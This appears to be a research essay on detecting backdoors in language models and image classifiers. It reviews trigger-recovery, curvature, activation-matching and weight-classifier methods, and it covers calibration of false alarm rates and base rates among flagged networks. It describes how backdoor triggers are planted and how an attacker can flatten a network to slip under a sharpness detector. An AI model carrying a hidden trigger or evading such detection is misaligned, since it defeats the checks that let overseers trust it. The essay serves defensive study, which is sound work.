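Researchers disagree about what a defender should need to know to detect a backdoor in a language model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) requires a practical method to assume nothing about the trigger or the behavior it sets off, because backdoored models act normally under almost all conditions. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that detection is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's aim. A language model has many harmless responses that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when prompted with "Respond Spanish:", and a general test for backdoors would flag them all.

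The second position seems right about language models that follow instructions, where a backdoor differs from a feature only in its aim. It applies less to an image classifier, where no innocent pattern should make the model assign every picture to the same class.

Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and compared ways of recovering the trigger when the defender knows the backdoor's purpose, such as stopping the model from refusing harmful requests. Two searches that follow the model's gradient never found the planted trigger, but they did find other phrases that stopped the refusals. A third method used the Hessian to score how much each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. Combined with a direct measure of refusal, it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

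This is the clearest case so far of second derivatives finding something that first derivatives missed. However, the method doesn't measure flatness, and it starts from a known aim and a list of candidate tokens. Candidates would be harder to list if the trigger were several words or a topic. The 42% is how often the method finds the trigger in models that have one, and it doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

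Ordinary tests also showed differences between these models and models fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy was nearly the same on three common benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it differed by between −7.5 and +10 points. These models were also easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. Hughes and colleagues think that a model damaged in this way would never reach users, so a careful attacker would have to avoid such damage.

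Methods that don't use curvature are improving too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for groups of inputs on which a suspect model's internal activations don't match those of a reference model. In all eight backdoored models tested, the group containing the trigger stood out, by between 7 and 205 standard deviations. The candidate inputs included the trigger, so the test shows that the method can pick it out of a list, which is easier than finding it without one. A new curvature test should have to beat methods like this one, as well as a plain accuracy check.

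### Calibrating a curvature test

A sharpness score means little without scores from clean networks trained the same way. Suppose a defender trains m such networks and flags a new one if it is sharper than all of them. If the new network is also clean and trained the same way, each of the m + 1 networks is equally likely to be the sharpest, so the false alarm rate is 1/(m + 1). That is 5% with 19 reference networks and 1% with 99. With only one, the number of clean networks in the backdoor measurements by Karim and colleagues, it is 50%. Training 99 reference networks is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

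Known poisoned networks can also help build a test. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained a simple classifier on the weights of many clean and poisoned networks and found that it worked well across many data sets. But such a classifier may recognize only the training recipes it has seen. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), changing the poisoning rate, learning rate and number of training passes reduced one such detector's accuracy from 100% to 0%.

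The reference networks must therefore cover the learning rates and dataset sizes that the suspect network may have used. Learning rate affects both the sharpness of clean networks and the success of the attack. In Granziol and Flynn's CIFAR-10 experiments with 0.1% poison, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.03 increased attack success from 2% to 77%. The experiments with MNIST digits showed that more clean training data can make a network look sharper. A defender who knows neither setting can't tell whether an unusual score comes from poison or from an ordinary difference in training.

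The measure should also give the same value for equivalent networks, and the defender should choose the measure, radius and cutoff before looking at the suspect network. Trying several measures and reporting the most alarming result raises the false alarm rate. Twenty independent measures, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, would flag 64% of clean networks at least once.

Results also depend on which examples and which saved version of the network are used. Scherlis and Belrose compared two local volumes, and which one was larger changed during training. Limited numerical precision can also create a false signal. When they lowered the cutoff to a KL divergence of 10⁻⁶, rounding error in the search for the region's edge made the poisoned network's volume collapse, which would have looked like strong evidence of poisoning.

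Lastly, the test has to work against an attacker who knows how it works. Granziol and Flynn cite earlier work on backdoors written directly into the weights, without poisoned training, whose largest Hessian eigenvalues were up to 100 times smaller. Flattening a language model may not be hard. Chen and colleagues widened the flat region of a small GPT-2 just by adding noise to its weights throughout pretraining. A fair trial would give the attacker the reference networks, the measure and the cutoff, then count how many backdoors still work after the attacker has brought the score below the cutoff.

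### How many flagged networks are poisoned?

When few networks are poisoned, most of the networks a test flags can be clean, even if its error rates are low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 networks are poisoned, and a test detects 90% of poisoned networks with a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 poisoned networks and 495 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged networks are poisoned. The table gives this percentage for other cases with the same detection rate.

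| Share of networks poisoned | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

When poisoning is rare, lowering the false alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. Detecting every poisoned network instead of 90% of them would increase the share of flagged networks that are poisoned only from 15% to 17%.

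Showing that a detector has a low false alarm rate takes many clean networks. BAN raised no false alarms on 60, but a detector with a false alarm rate of 4.9% would also raise none 5% of the time. If BAN's rate were that high and 1% of networks were poisoned, only about 17% of its flags would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean networks with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

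The same arithmetic applies to CLIBE's search for real backdoors. Zeng and colleagues ran CLIBE on 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and it flagged one. At a false alarm rate of 3%, we would expect one or two flags even if all 49 were clean. The flag alone was therefore weak evidence, and the case against that model depends on the separate evidence of backdoor behavior that they sent to Hugging Face.

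A test can still be a useful first step when 85% of its alarms are false, if checking a flagged network takes little work. In the example, it reduces 10,000 networks to 585 and misses 10 poisoned ones. If a second test has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, 77% of the networks that both tests flag are poisoned. Two sharpness measures wouldn't make independent mistakes, because an unusual learning rate or a larger training set could raise both. A search for the trigger would make a better second test.
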